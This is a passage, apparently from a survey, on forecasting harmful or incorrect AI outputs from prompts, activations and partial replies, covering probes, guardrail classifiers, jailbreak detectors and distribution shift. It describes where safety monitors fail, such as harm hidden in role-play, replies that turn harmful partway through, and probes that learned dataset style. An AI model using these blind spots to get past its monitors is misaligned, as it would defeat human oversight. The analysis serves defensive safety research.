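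A plausible reason is that the activations at the end of a prompt can reflect only what the model has computed while processing the prompt. A model that answers at once does little further computation, so those activations should carry a lot of information about the result. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in which it tries a method, finds a mistake and starts again. Whether it succeeds depends partly on random choices that come after the prompt. Long reasoning may also correct the errors that were easiest to foresee, so that more of the remaining ones are accidental.

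*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) supports the first part of this account. Its probes predicted which answer a model would give before the model had written any reasoning. On all but one dataset, the probes were considerably less accurate for GPT-OSS-20B than for models without reasoning training. The paper hypothesizes that reasoning models mostly work out the answer in the written reasoning, while the other models have largely determined it beforehand.

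Even reasoning models seem to make some decisions early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that linear probes could predict whether a model would call an external tool before its visible reasoning began. Changing the activations along the same direction often changed the decision, so the signal was more than a coincidence. A model can decide whether to use a tool from the request alone, but solving a problem requires finding something the request doesn't contain. Refusing a harmful request may be more like the tool decision. If so, long reasoning would interfere less with predicting refusals than with predicting whether an answer will be correct.

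Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that some of the lost signal is still in the activations but no longer lies along a straight line. A small neural network trained on the same activations had an average AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. The separate results show that much of both the loss and the recovery comes from one very small test.

| Test set | Problems | Accuracy, low to high effort | Linear probe, low effort | Linear probe, high effort | Neural network, high effort |
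|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 87% to 92% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90% to 94% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40% to 93% | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Average | | | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

At high effort the model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems. The AUROC is therefore computed from just 56 pairs, each matching one of those two failures with one of the 28 successes, and moving either failure up or down the ranking could change the score a lot. On the two larger sets the neural network did worse than the linear probe, so there is little evidence that it recovered anything the linear probe missed.

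The rise in accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% is for MATH alone, where the linear probe did no worse. The best evidence that longer reasoning makes forecasts worse comes from the AMC problems, which are not part of the average. On 2,975 of them, accuracy rose from 60% to 84% and the linear probe's AUROC dropped from 0.79 to 0.69. Several hundred failures remained at high effort, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is probably real, but smaller than the average suggests and absent from at least one large benchmark.

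### When the same question gets different answers

Every predictor here makes one forecast per question, but a model's answers to the same question can be flaky, right on one attempt and wrong on another. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this flakiness in *Humanity’s First Exam*, using 544 prompts that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered each prompt several times.

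The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They also solved every group at least once, so they had the ability each task required. But when Kelly and colleagues counted a group as solved only if the model was right every time, across repeats and variants, the average dropped to 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

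These rates are probably higher than for ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The failures are still a serious problem for an assessor that relies on estimates of difficulty. The questions are easy and the models can do them, so it would predict "pass" almost every time.

Rewording has a similar effect on older benchmarks. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of the same questions. On GSM8K, the median model answered 94% of the original questions correctly. Of the questions it got wrong, it answered 64% correctly in at least one other wording and 28% correctly in most other wordings. It also failed at least one other wording of 18% of the questions it had originally got right.

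A predictor trained on one answer to one wording therefore learns from misleading labels. With the median figures, a model would fail about 56 of the 902 GSM8K questions in that test, including about 16 it usually gets right. Those 16 would get the same label as questions the model can't do.

Randomness also limits how well any predictor can score. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time on half of all questions and 14% of the time on the other half. A predictor that knew these probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.70 when scored on single answers. A low AUROC can therefore mean that the model is erratic rather than that the predictor is poor, and it is hard to tell which without running each question many times.

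Forecasts for groups of questions avoid much of this difficulty, because random successes and failures average out. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than on text. An operator could therefore double-check every answer to a request to count objects in a picture, without knowing which counts will be wrong.

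## Predicting harmful outputs from the prompt

Mishra and colleagues gave seven models the same prompts to find out how well a prompt's label predicts whether the reply will be harmful.

### Seven models and 6,000 prompts

The prompts came from four public sources. AdvBench supplied 520 plainly harmful instructions, and Chatbot Arena supplied 1,224 ordinary requests from users. The other two sources mix harmless prompts with prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a model ignore its instructions. In total, 53% of the prompts are labeled "malicious".

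Seven open models answered every prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each reply complied with a malicious request. Mishra and colleagues dropped 56 replies that got no clear verdict. That left 41,944 prompt-reply pairs, of which 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.1% |
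| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.5% |

The prompt and reply labels agreed for only 50.46% of pairs. Unrelated labels with the same frequencies would agree for about 47%. Nearly all the disagreement came from malicious prompts that received safe replies. The figures imply that blocking every malicious prompt would have stopped at least 1,470 of the 1,535 harmful replies, but also more than 20,000 safe ones, giving a fail recall of about 96% and a precision of about 7%.

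The 50% figure probably makes prompt labels look worse than they are. About five in six of the malicious prompts are labeled malicious because they are prompt injections, and an injection that asks for something harmless won't lead to a harmful reply. Measuring agreement on the AdvBench prompts alone would be a fairer test.

The labels on the replies are also uncertain. The agreement rates in the human check imply that one person confirmed 138 of the judge's 163 "harmful" verdicts (85%) and the other confirmed only 94 (58%).

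### Why the forecast has to be about one model

Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 got a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models. Among those 509, 159 prompts got a harmful reply from exactly one model, and only 18 got one from all seven.

Chance explains some of this, since each model answered each prompt only once, and Larsen found that the same model can refuse a harmful request in one run and comply in another. But failures also cluster within model families, which chance can't explain. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no other model did. Seven models form 35 possible trios, and at most 332 prompts had exactly three failures. If every trio were equally likely, the Gemma trio would account for fewer than ten of those prompts.

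A predictor that ignores which model will answer can be only so accurate, however well it judges the prompts. Suppose an operator knew the 509 dangerous prompts in advance and blocked them for all seven models. That would block 3,563 replies, of which 1,535 were harmful, so precision would be only 43%. Blocking just the 18 prompts that drew harmful replies from every model would raise precision to 100% but stop only 8% of the harmful replies.

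Even a perfect ranking of the prompts by how many models fail would have an AUPRC of only 0.63 to 0.81, depending on how the failures divide among the prompts where two to six models failed. To do better, a predictor needs information about the model.

Larger models also differ widely in how often they give unsafe replies. On *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, 49.5% of a Qwen model's replies were unsafe, compared with 20.7% of GPT-4o's.

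### What classifiers found in the prompt

Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts and their replies, then tested each with and without the reply. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.036.

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and reply | Precision, prompt only | Precision, prompt and reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.444 | 0.683 | 46.5% | 64.4% |
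| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49.0% | 57.6% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7.1% | 74.9% |

Given only the prompt, four of the five classifiers did far better than guessing, so prompts contain useful signs of a harmful reply. But more than half of the replies these classifiers would have blocked were safe. Their AUPRC rose by 0.19 to 0.31 when they saw the reply.

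Llama Guard ranked first among the classifiers when given the reply and last when given only the prompt. With prompts alone, it had to flag about 43% of all pairs to catch 85% of the harmful ones. Its developers built it to screen both prompts and replies, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that it relies more on the reply. Its low score therefore shows that it copes badly with missing input, and is not evidence that prompts are poor predictors of harmful replies.

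The other four classifiers had the same handicap because they were also trained on complete pairs. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a classifier on prompts alone and that one might do better. The prompt-only input also did not identify the model that would answer. The range of 0.38 to 0.51 is therefore better read as a minimum for prompt-based prediction.

The corpus records which model wrote each reply, so other researchers could fill both gaps. Their main difficulty would be a shortage of harmful replies. Qwen 2.5 14B gave only about 90 to the 6,000 prompts, which is few for training and testing a predictor specific to that model.

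### How much the start of a reply adds

Mishra and colleagues also gave the classifiers progressively more of each reply, in steps of 10% of its length. For four of the five classifiers, the first 10% produced most of the improvement over the prompt alone. With 30% of the reply, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-reply AUPRC. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with the prompt alone to about 0.78 with 30% of the reply and 0.885 with all of it.

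This suggests that a service could start a reply, check it early and stop it if necessary. But a service doesn't know how long a reply will be until the model finishes, so it can't check at 30%. It would have to check after a fixed number of tokens, which might be most of a short reply and very little of a long one. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a monitor from start to finish, so they cannot say how many safe replies it would stop or how much harmful text it would let through before stopping a reply.

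Early detection may also look easier in tests than it is in use, because most harmful replies in the usual datasets are harmful from the start. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a classifier trained to score replies token by token. Of the 144,721 harmful replies in the classifier's original training data, 98% were harmful from the first token.

To see what the classifier had learned, the researchers generated 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The classifier flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply, which it probably would have done in some pairs if it had been responding to the text of the replies. It seems to have based its verdict mostly on the prompt.

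On the harmful replies, half of the classifier's alarms came at least 40 tokens before the harmful passage began. But it also raised many alarms on the safe replies, so the early alarms are weak evidence of successful forecasting.

Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 more replies, including safe and harmful replies to the same prompts, and averaged the copy's weights with the original's. This raised the average F1 score across six benchmarks, which combines precision and recall, from 72.8 to 83.6. In an earlier round, averaging had improved the benchmark score but reduced the classifier's detection rate for mid-reply harm from 72.6% to 47.6%. A team that chose a monitor by its benchmark score could therefore pick one that is worse at catching replies that turn harmful partway through.

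Mishra and colleagues' data includes seven replies to each prompt, which allows a similar check. Llama Guard scored 0.885. A perfect ranking of prompts could reach only 0.81, so Llama Guard must be using the replies. The other four classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71, which a very good prompt-only predictor might match. They gained from seeing the replies but may still depend heavily on the prompts.

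Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor to predict whether an unfinished reply will become harmful. Their example, a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must", contains no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing it would. For each partial reply in the training data, four models wrote four continuations each. A judge model scored the 16 completed replies, and the average score became the label. If 12 replies scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the label would be 0.75.

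In a test on 813 harmful replies, the largest version of the monitor flagged 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. It also flagged 4.5% of the safe replies in a benchmark designed to provoke false alarms. In 91% of the 813 replies, however, the first sentence was already harmful, so the test provides little evidence about replies that turn harmful later.

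### A forecast after one token

ForeSight makes its forecast from the model's activations after one token. Wang and colleagues built it in five steps.

1. The target model wrote complete replies to prompts from five safety datasets, and three other language models judged each reply. Wang and colleagues kept only the replies on which all three judges agreed.
2. They recorded the target model's activations after the first token, at several layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 92,160 numbers per reply.
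3. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. They ranked the numbers by the size of their weights and kept the top ones until these made up 35% of the total weight. About 39,000 numbers remained.
4. Many of these rise and fall together, so a clustering algorithm grouped them and replaced each group with its average. This left 648 numbers.
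5. They gave more weight to layers whose linear classifiers had done well on validation data. A small neural network then turned the 648 numbers into a probability that the complete reply would be harmful.

Judging complete replies takes place only during training. In use, ForeSight needs one token and a very small calculation.

Wang and colleagues tested ForeSight on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their F1 score appears to be the average of one score for harmful replies and one for safe replies. The last column shows the average when they trained ForeSight on one dataset and tested it on the other four.

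| Target model | F1 on the five datasets | Average | Average on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–79 | 73 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72–83 | 77 | 63 |

ForeSight had the best F1 in nine of ten comparisons with other methods. On unfamiliar datasets, it also beat the three methods Wang and colleagues compared it with. But its average of 52 is barely useful, because guessing by coin toss would score about 49 on the Llama replies.

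Some of the main scores are also based on very few harmful replies. Qwen3 8B refused so reliably that the judges unanimously called only nine of its 550 replies to the HarmEval dataset harmful. ForeSight's F1 of 83 on HarmEval is consistent with a test set of 94 replies in which it caught the one harmful reply and raised one false alarm. Its accuracy was 98.9%, the same as a rule that calls every reply safe would get.

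There is also little evidence that the selection and clustering help. On HarmEval with Llama, accuracy was 79.1% with them and 74.4% using all the activations. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 86 replies, in which case the improvement would be four more correct verdicts.

Wang and colleagues kept only the replies on which the judges were unanimous, which removed the hardest cases. This excluded about 24% of Llama's replies and 13% of Qwen's, including about two thirds of the Qwen replies that at least one judge called harmful. A service would still have to decide what to do with such replies. When Wang and colleagues scored the excluded replies separately, ForeSight's risk scores tended to be higher for replies that more judges had called harmful, but the correlation was weak (0.34 on average).

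ForeSight raised false alarms when a dangerous-sounding prompt received a safe or evasive reply. It missed harmful replies that were accompanied by warnings, and prompts that hid a harmful request in a role-play or a hypothetical question. These mistakes resemble those of the classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0*.

Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on activations after the first output token. They also applied it, without retraining, to the activations before that token, and accuracy dropped. They conclude that the first token adds information. This is plausible, but accuracy may also have dropped because the classifier was trained for a different position. Mishra and colleagues' classifiers were likewise built for a different input than the one used in the test without any output.

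Instead of blocking, an operator can also try a different first token. Wang and colleagues took 25 prompts to which Llama had given harmful replies and tried other first tokens until ForeSight predicted low risk. They found a low-risk token for 21 prompts, and 17 of the new replies were safe. They report no comparison with picking another first token at random, which might also have produced many safe replies.

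### Forecasting a refusal

A guardrail doesn't need to block a harmful request that the model will refuse anyway. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received each request in a new conversation.

| Model | Right predictions | Right when confidence was 5 | Share with confidence 5 |
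|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.3% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 96.4% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 89.8% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 76.3% | 79% |

An operator could accept only Claude Sonnet 4.5's most confident predictions and treat the rest as inconclusive, which would give a coverage of 85% and a selective risk of 1.7%. The same rule would raise the selective risk for Llama, which was less accurate when it was most confident. Llama often predicted a refusal and then complied.

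Accuracy for all four models fell to between 56% and 79% on requests they refused in some wordings and answered in others. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another, as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 57%.

Predicting refusal is still only part of predicting harm, because most replies that are not refusals are harmless. Some detectors also use signs of refusal to make a different forecast. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, calculate how probable a set of refusing openings and a set of agreeing openings would be as the model's next words. The score is

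score = average log-probability of refusing openings − average log-probability of agreeing openings.

A high score means the model is inclined to refuse, so the method flags the prompt as harmful. The calculation reuses the model's work on the prompt, so it takes about as long as producing one token. Across eight models and five datasets, the average F1 for each model was between 79 and 86.

But Yang and colleagues compared the flags with labels on the prompts. The score would often be misleading as a forecast of harmful output, because a high score means the model is likely to refuse, and so likely to reply safely. The dangerous case is a harmful request with a low score. A predictor could look for such cases by combining a separate prompt classifier with a forecast of whether the model will refuse. Neither Gondil nor Yang and colleagues tested this.

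### When a guardrail's verdict is not good enough

ForeSight and the classifiers of Mishra and colleagues must classify every case as harmful or safe. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) adds an inconclusive verdict to an existing guardrail. Its predictor takes an input and the guardrail's decision and estimates the probability that the decision is right. If the estimate is above a threshold, the service accepts the decision. Otherwise, it can pass the input to a slower but better check.

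Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft designed the method for services whose privacy rules stop staff from reading users' prompts. The predictor learns from labeled public datasets and needs no access to the guardrail's internals. They tested it on 13 datasets, each time leaving the test dataset out of training.

They then ranked the guardrail's decisions from most to least trustworthy and calculated the error rate among the top 1%, the top 2% and so on. The resulting risk–coverage curve shows what share of decisions a service can keep at each level of selective risk, which is the error rate among the decisions it keeps. Qwen3Guard, one of three guardrails in the study, was right on 68% of inputs on average. With the best predictor, a service could keep about 36% of its decisions at a 10% error rate, or 60% at a 20% error rate.

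In a batch of 1,000 decisions, a 10% risk limit would mean accepting 360, including 36 mistakes. If a third of all 1,000 were wrong, the other 640 would contain about 300 mistakes. The ranking is useful, since nearly half of the decisions sent for checking would be wrong, but almost two thirds of all decisions would need checking.

An operator would also struggle to find the right threshold. Faulkner and colleagues drew the curves using the true labels of the test data, which a service doesn't have for its own traffic. The predicted probabilities can't replace those labels, because even the best-calibrated predictor's estimates differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank decisions and setting the threshold from measured error rates.

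CorrectGuard also has a different target from ForeSight. In CorrectGuard, a guardrail's decision is correct if it matches the label on the input, such as "prompt injection", whatever the model would have replied. Three of its 13 datasets also supplied prompts for Mishra and colleagues' data, where the labels on prompts and replies agreed only half the time. A guardrail could classify all of those prompts correctly and still block thousands of safe replies.

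### Blocking at once or waiting for some output

Blocking a request based on the prompt alone stops a harmful reply before any of it is written. It also saves the computation needed to generate the reply, which can be large when a model reasons at length. An attacker can't evade the block by asking the model to begin with a harmless introduction. Mishra and colleagues favour monitoring the reply, but suggest keeping prompt-based blocking for the most severe kinds of harm.

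A classifier that waits for the reply has much better evidence and can catch harm that the prompt barely hints at. Lenin and colleagues describe an innocent question about a pesticide's toxicity, where the reply drifts after several paragraphs into instructions for making the pesticide. Hidden instructions in documents and web pages that a model reads while answering can have a similar effect.

For a rough comparison, we can reuse the earlier penalties for Chow's rule, which were 50 for each harmful reply that gets through and 1 for each safe reply blocked. The counts below come from Mishra and colleagues' 6,998 test pairs.

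| Policy | Harmful replies let through | Safe replies blocked | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 249 | 0 | 12,450 |
| Block on the prompt (DeBERTa) | 97 | 175 | 5,025 |
| Check the finished reply (Llama Guard) | 31 | 73 | 1,623 |

Both policies are much better than no guardrail, and checking finished replies is clearly the best. The totals leave out delay and computation, and both classifiers used thresholds that maximise F1 rather than minimise these penalties. A lower threshold for DeBERTa would let fewer harmful replies through and block more safe ones.

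Checking during generation avoids most of the delay. A service can hold back the first part of each reply until the first check, but this protects users only from harm that shows early. Lenin and colleagues point out that when a reply turns harmful later, users have already received everything between the start of the harm and the alarm, unless the service keeps a buffer throughout.

Forecasts from the prompt can also guide checking, as Google's forecasts do for its tests. Checking the replies that DeBERTa flagged, instead of blocking them, would mean examining 4.7% of all replies and finding up to 61% of the harmful ones. It would also avoid automatically refusing the 175 users whose flagged replies were safe. The other 97 harmful replies would go unchecked because the classifier let their prompts through.

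## How predictors fare on prompts from new sources

DeBERTa's fail recall was 61% on test prompts from the same four sources as its training prompts. A real service gets prompts from many other sources, and its users, model and mix of requests change over time. Some of these changes require a new predictor, while simple arithmetic can correct for others.

### What breaks when conditions change

A predictor ranks prompts by risk score, uses a threshold to turn the scores into verdicts, and comes with an estimate of how often those verdicts are wrong. Each can fail without the others. If only the threshold is wrong, a team can adjust it after labelling a sample of new prompts. If the ranking is wrong, no threshold will separate the failures from the successes, and the team needs different training data or a different method.

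| What changes | Ranking | Threshold | Estimate of its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that fail | Stays as good as before | Wrong, but easy to correct | Precision is wrong, fail recall is still right |
| Kinds of prompt | Can fail | Can fail | Unreliable |
| The model that answers | Fails where the model's failures have moved | Can fail | Unreliable |
| Users who adapt to the predictor | Fails on the prompts they choose | Moving it may help only briefly | Too optimistic |

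All four changes break the exchangeability assumption that conformal guarantees require. Calibrating each verdict separately still works, however, if only the share of failures has changed.

### The same predictor at another base rate

Suppose a predictor flags 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. These are its results on a million prompts:

| Harmful prompts | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
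|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% |
| One in 100 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| One in 1,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

At one harmful prompt in a thousand, the predictor raises about 55 false alarms for each real catch.

A probability learned from balanced data is wrong for the same reason, but a team can correct it. With odds defined as p/(1 − p), the correction is

odds in use = predicted odds × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training).

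A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a prompt is harmful. If half the training prompts were harmful but only one in a thousand is harmful in use, the corrected odds are 4 to 999, a probability of 0.004. With the penalties used earlier for Chow's rule, an operator should block above 0.8 and allow below 0.004, so the correction moves this prompt from the threshold for blocking to the threshold for allowing. Blocking would be justified only if the uncorrected score were above 0.99975.

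The correction assumes that harmful prompts and harmless prompts each look as they did in training. It also needs an estimate of the new base rate. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten harmful prompts, so the estimate will be rough.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with hacking. Because attacks are rare, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, one missed attack still counts about as much as 100 false alarms.

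### Probes tested on unfamiliar datasets

Three studies trained probes on some public datasets and tested them on others. These probes predict whether a prompt is malicious, not whether the model's reply would be harmful. ForeSight, which does predict harmful output, also did much worse on unfamiliar datasets.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained two probes for each of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe learned to distinguish harmful questions from harmless instructions. They took the harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the harmful questions from BeaverTailsEval for one probe and ForbiddenQuestions for the other. They then tested the probes on held-out prompts from the same sources and on three new datasets.

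| Test prompts | Right verdicts, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | 98.8%–100% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79%–95% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 0%–31% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 0.4%–43% |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but it was much larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Accuracy dropped by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a dataset of harmless prompts, and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful datasets. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless regardless of content, so an operator who checked only for false alarms would have noticed little wrong.

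A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this. In half of the 28 comparisons on harmful datasets, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of the harmless Dolly prompts. One probe for Llama 70B flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly, so flagging 5.4% of all prompts at random would have caught more of HarmBench. This means the probe ranked prompts wrongly at least among its highest scores. The study reports accuracy at only one threshold, so it doesn't show how well the probes ranked the other prompts.

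### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned the style of the training datasets. To check, they first trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was right 84% to 100% of the time on prompts from familiar datasets, so those datasets are easy to tell apart without any understanding of harm.

They then asked GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the new prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the structure of these prompts, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them.

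Individual words also misled the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with dangerous-sounding vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. Using activations from other layers or other kinds of classifier didn't solve the problem.

The rewritten prompts are an imperfect control because GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded like the original words. One of the examples turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes", so odd English may have caused some of the false alarms. The rewording test still makes style the most likely explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the failure on HarmBench and AdvBench came from style.

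When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts from four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. So the models could recognise the harm, and the probes failed because they had learned an easier way to separate their training data.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Training on more datasets should make such shortcuts less useful. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary emails and instructions hidden in documents. Fomin merged two similar datasets, then left out each dataset in turn, training a linear probe on the rest and testing it on the one left out. The table compares the pooled results with those of the usual method, which mixes all the datasets before splitting the prompts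 into training and test sets.

| Model | AUROC, mixed datasets | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes still ranked prompts far better than chance, but the usual test had made them look almost perfect. This was partly because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by detecting which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time from Llama's activations, and 96.6% of the time from features extracted from those activations. Even on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower when the probe had not trained on the dataset.

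Results for individual datasets show that poor ranking and a poorly chosen threshold are separate problems. On BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, the Llama probe ranked prompts poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.655. Elsewhere the main problem was the threshold. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the dataset. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the overall F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, but Fomin found the 0.01 value using the test labels, which an operator wouldn't have.

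False alarm rates varied just as much. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flagged 0.4% of the harmless instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails from the energy company Enron. An operator who had measured the false alarm rate only on Dolly would have greatly underestimated the rate on the emails.

Even this test may be too easy, because the training data can still include a dataset similar to the one left out. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain direct requests for harmful help. When Fomin left out both at once, the probe's accuracy on them dropped from 71% to 45%.

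Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data hardly helped, changing overall performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. One removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. It improved detection on one set of email attacks by 21 points but reduced it by 34 points on InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the results of tool calls. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks, so removing it makes some attacks harder to detect.

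### Asking the model to classify the prompt

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had more success by changing the activations than by changing the probe. They append an instruction to the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe uses the activations at the end of this instruction. The service then discards the instruction and answers the original message, so the reply doesn't change. The method processes only 29 extra tokens, and the probe still makes its prediction before the model produces any output.

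They tested this on 13 datasets, again leaving out one at a time. For nine of the datasets, they ranked the malicious prompts against a shared pool of harmless ones. The table gives the gain in hundredths of AUROC and the share of malicious prompts the probe catches when it flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Model | AUROC gain | AUROC gain with labels "A" and "B" | Caught without instruction | Caught with instruction |
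|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 3.6 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3.2 | 2.7 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 30% | 35% |

Asking the model to classify the prompt seems to matter more for the ranking than the names of the classes. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised AUROC about as much as meaningful ones, while an unrelated fact about the ocean made almost no difference for Llama or Qwen. But the names did matter when false alarms had to be rare. In that setting, the Llama probe caught 8 percentage points fewer malicious prompts with "A" and "B" than with no instruction.

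David and Fomin claim only that the probe now ranks prompts better on unfamiliar datasets, not that it detects harmfulness itself. The gain is also small compared with the base-rate problem. If one prompt in a thousand is malicious, the improved Llama probe would still raise about 20 false alarms for each attack it caught.

### How far benchmarks are from ordinary chat

Testing a predictor on a benchmark left out of its training shows how well it works on another benchmark, which may have little in common with what users send. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 between benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real messages. Measured by meaning, it was 0.19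 and 0.055.

Benchmark prompts are thus more than three times as similar to each other as they are to ordinary chat. Part of this difference is expected, because people use chatbots for so many purposes that two ordinary messages probably also have little in common.

Kaur also cautions that a benchmark of harmful requests should look different from ordinary chat, such as questions about recipes and homework, but could still resemble what real attackers send. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

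A clean test result applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose 2% of real prompts are of a kind missing from the benchmark, and the model fails on every one of them. Its failure rate in use is then at least 2%, and adding more prompts of the kinds already in the benchmark would not reveal it. A predictor's error rate on a benchmark is limited in the same way. To know the error rate on real traffic, a team has to either assume that the two sets of prompts are alike in the ways that affect the predictor's errors, or label a sample of the traffic and measure it.

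### When the model changes

An update to the model can change which prompts it fails on, even if users keep sending the same prompts. Switching between two models illustrates the possible effect. In the replies collected by Mishra and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful replies to about 90 of the 6,000 prompts, and Gemma 3 27B to about 370. If an operator had a perfect list of Qwen's failures and then switched to Gemma, the list would cover at most 90 of Gemma's failures, a fail recall of at most 24%. A check for unfamiliar prompts would not detect the change, because the prompts are the same as before.

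Replacing one company's model with another's is an extreme case, and none of the three probe studies tests an update directly. The closest evidence is from Fomin, who trained a separate probe for each model. With InjecAgent left out of training, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of that dataset's attacks, and the probe for Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. The probe for Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same family as Llama 3.1 8B, caught 29% or 65%, depending on the layer. So a team can't assume that a probe will work as well after an upgrade, even if it retrains the probe on the same data. The team has to run its test prompts through the new model and, if the probe is meant to predict harmful output, judge the new replies too.

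### When users change their tactics

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month, using only the prompt's text. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later.

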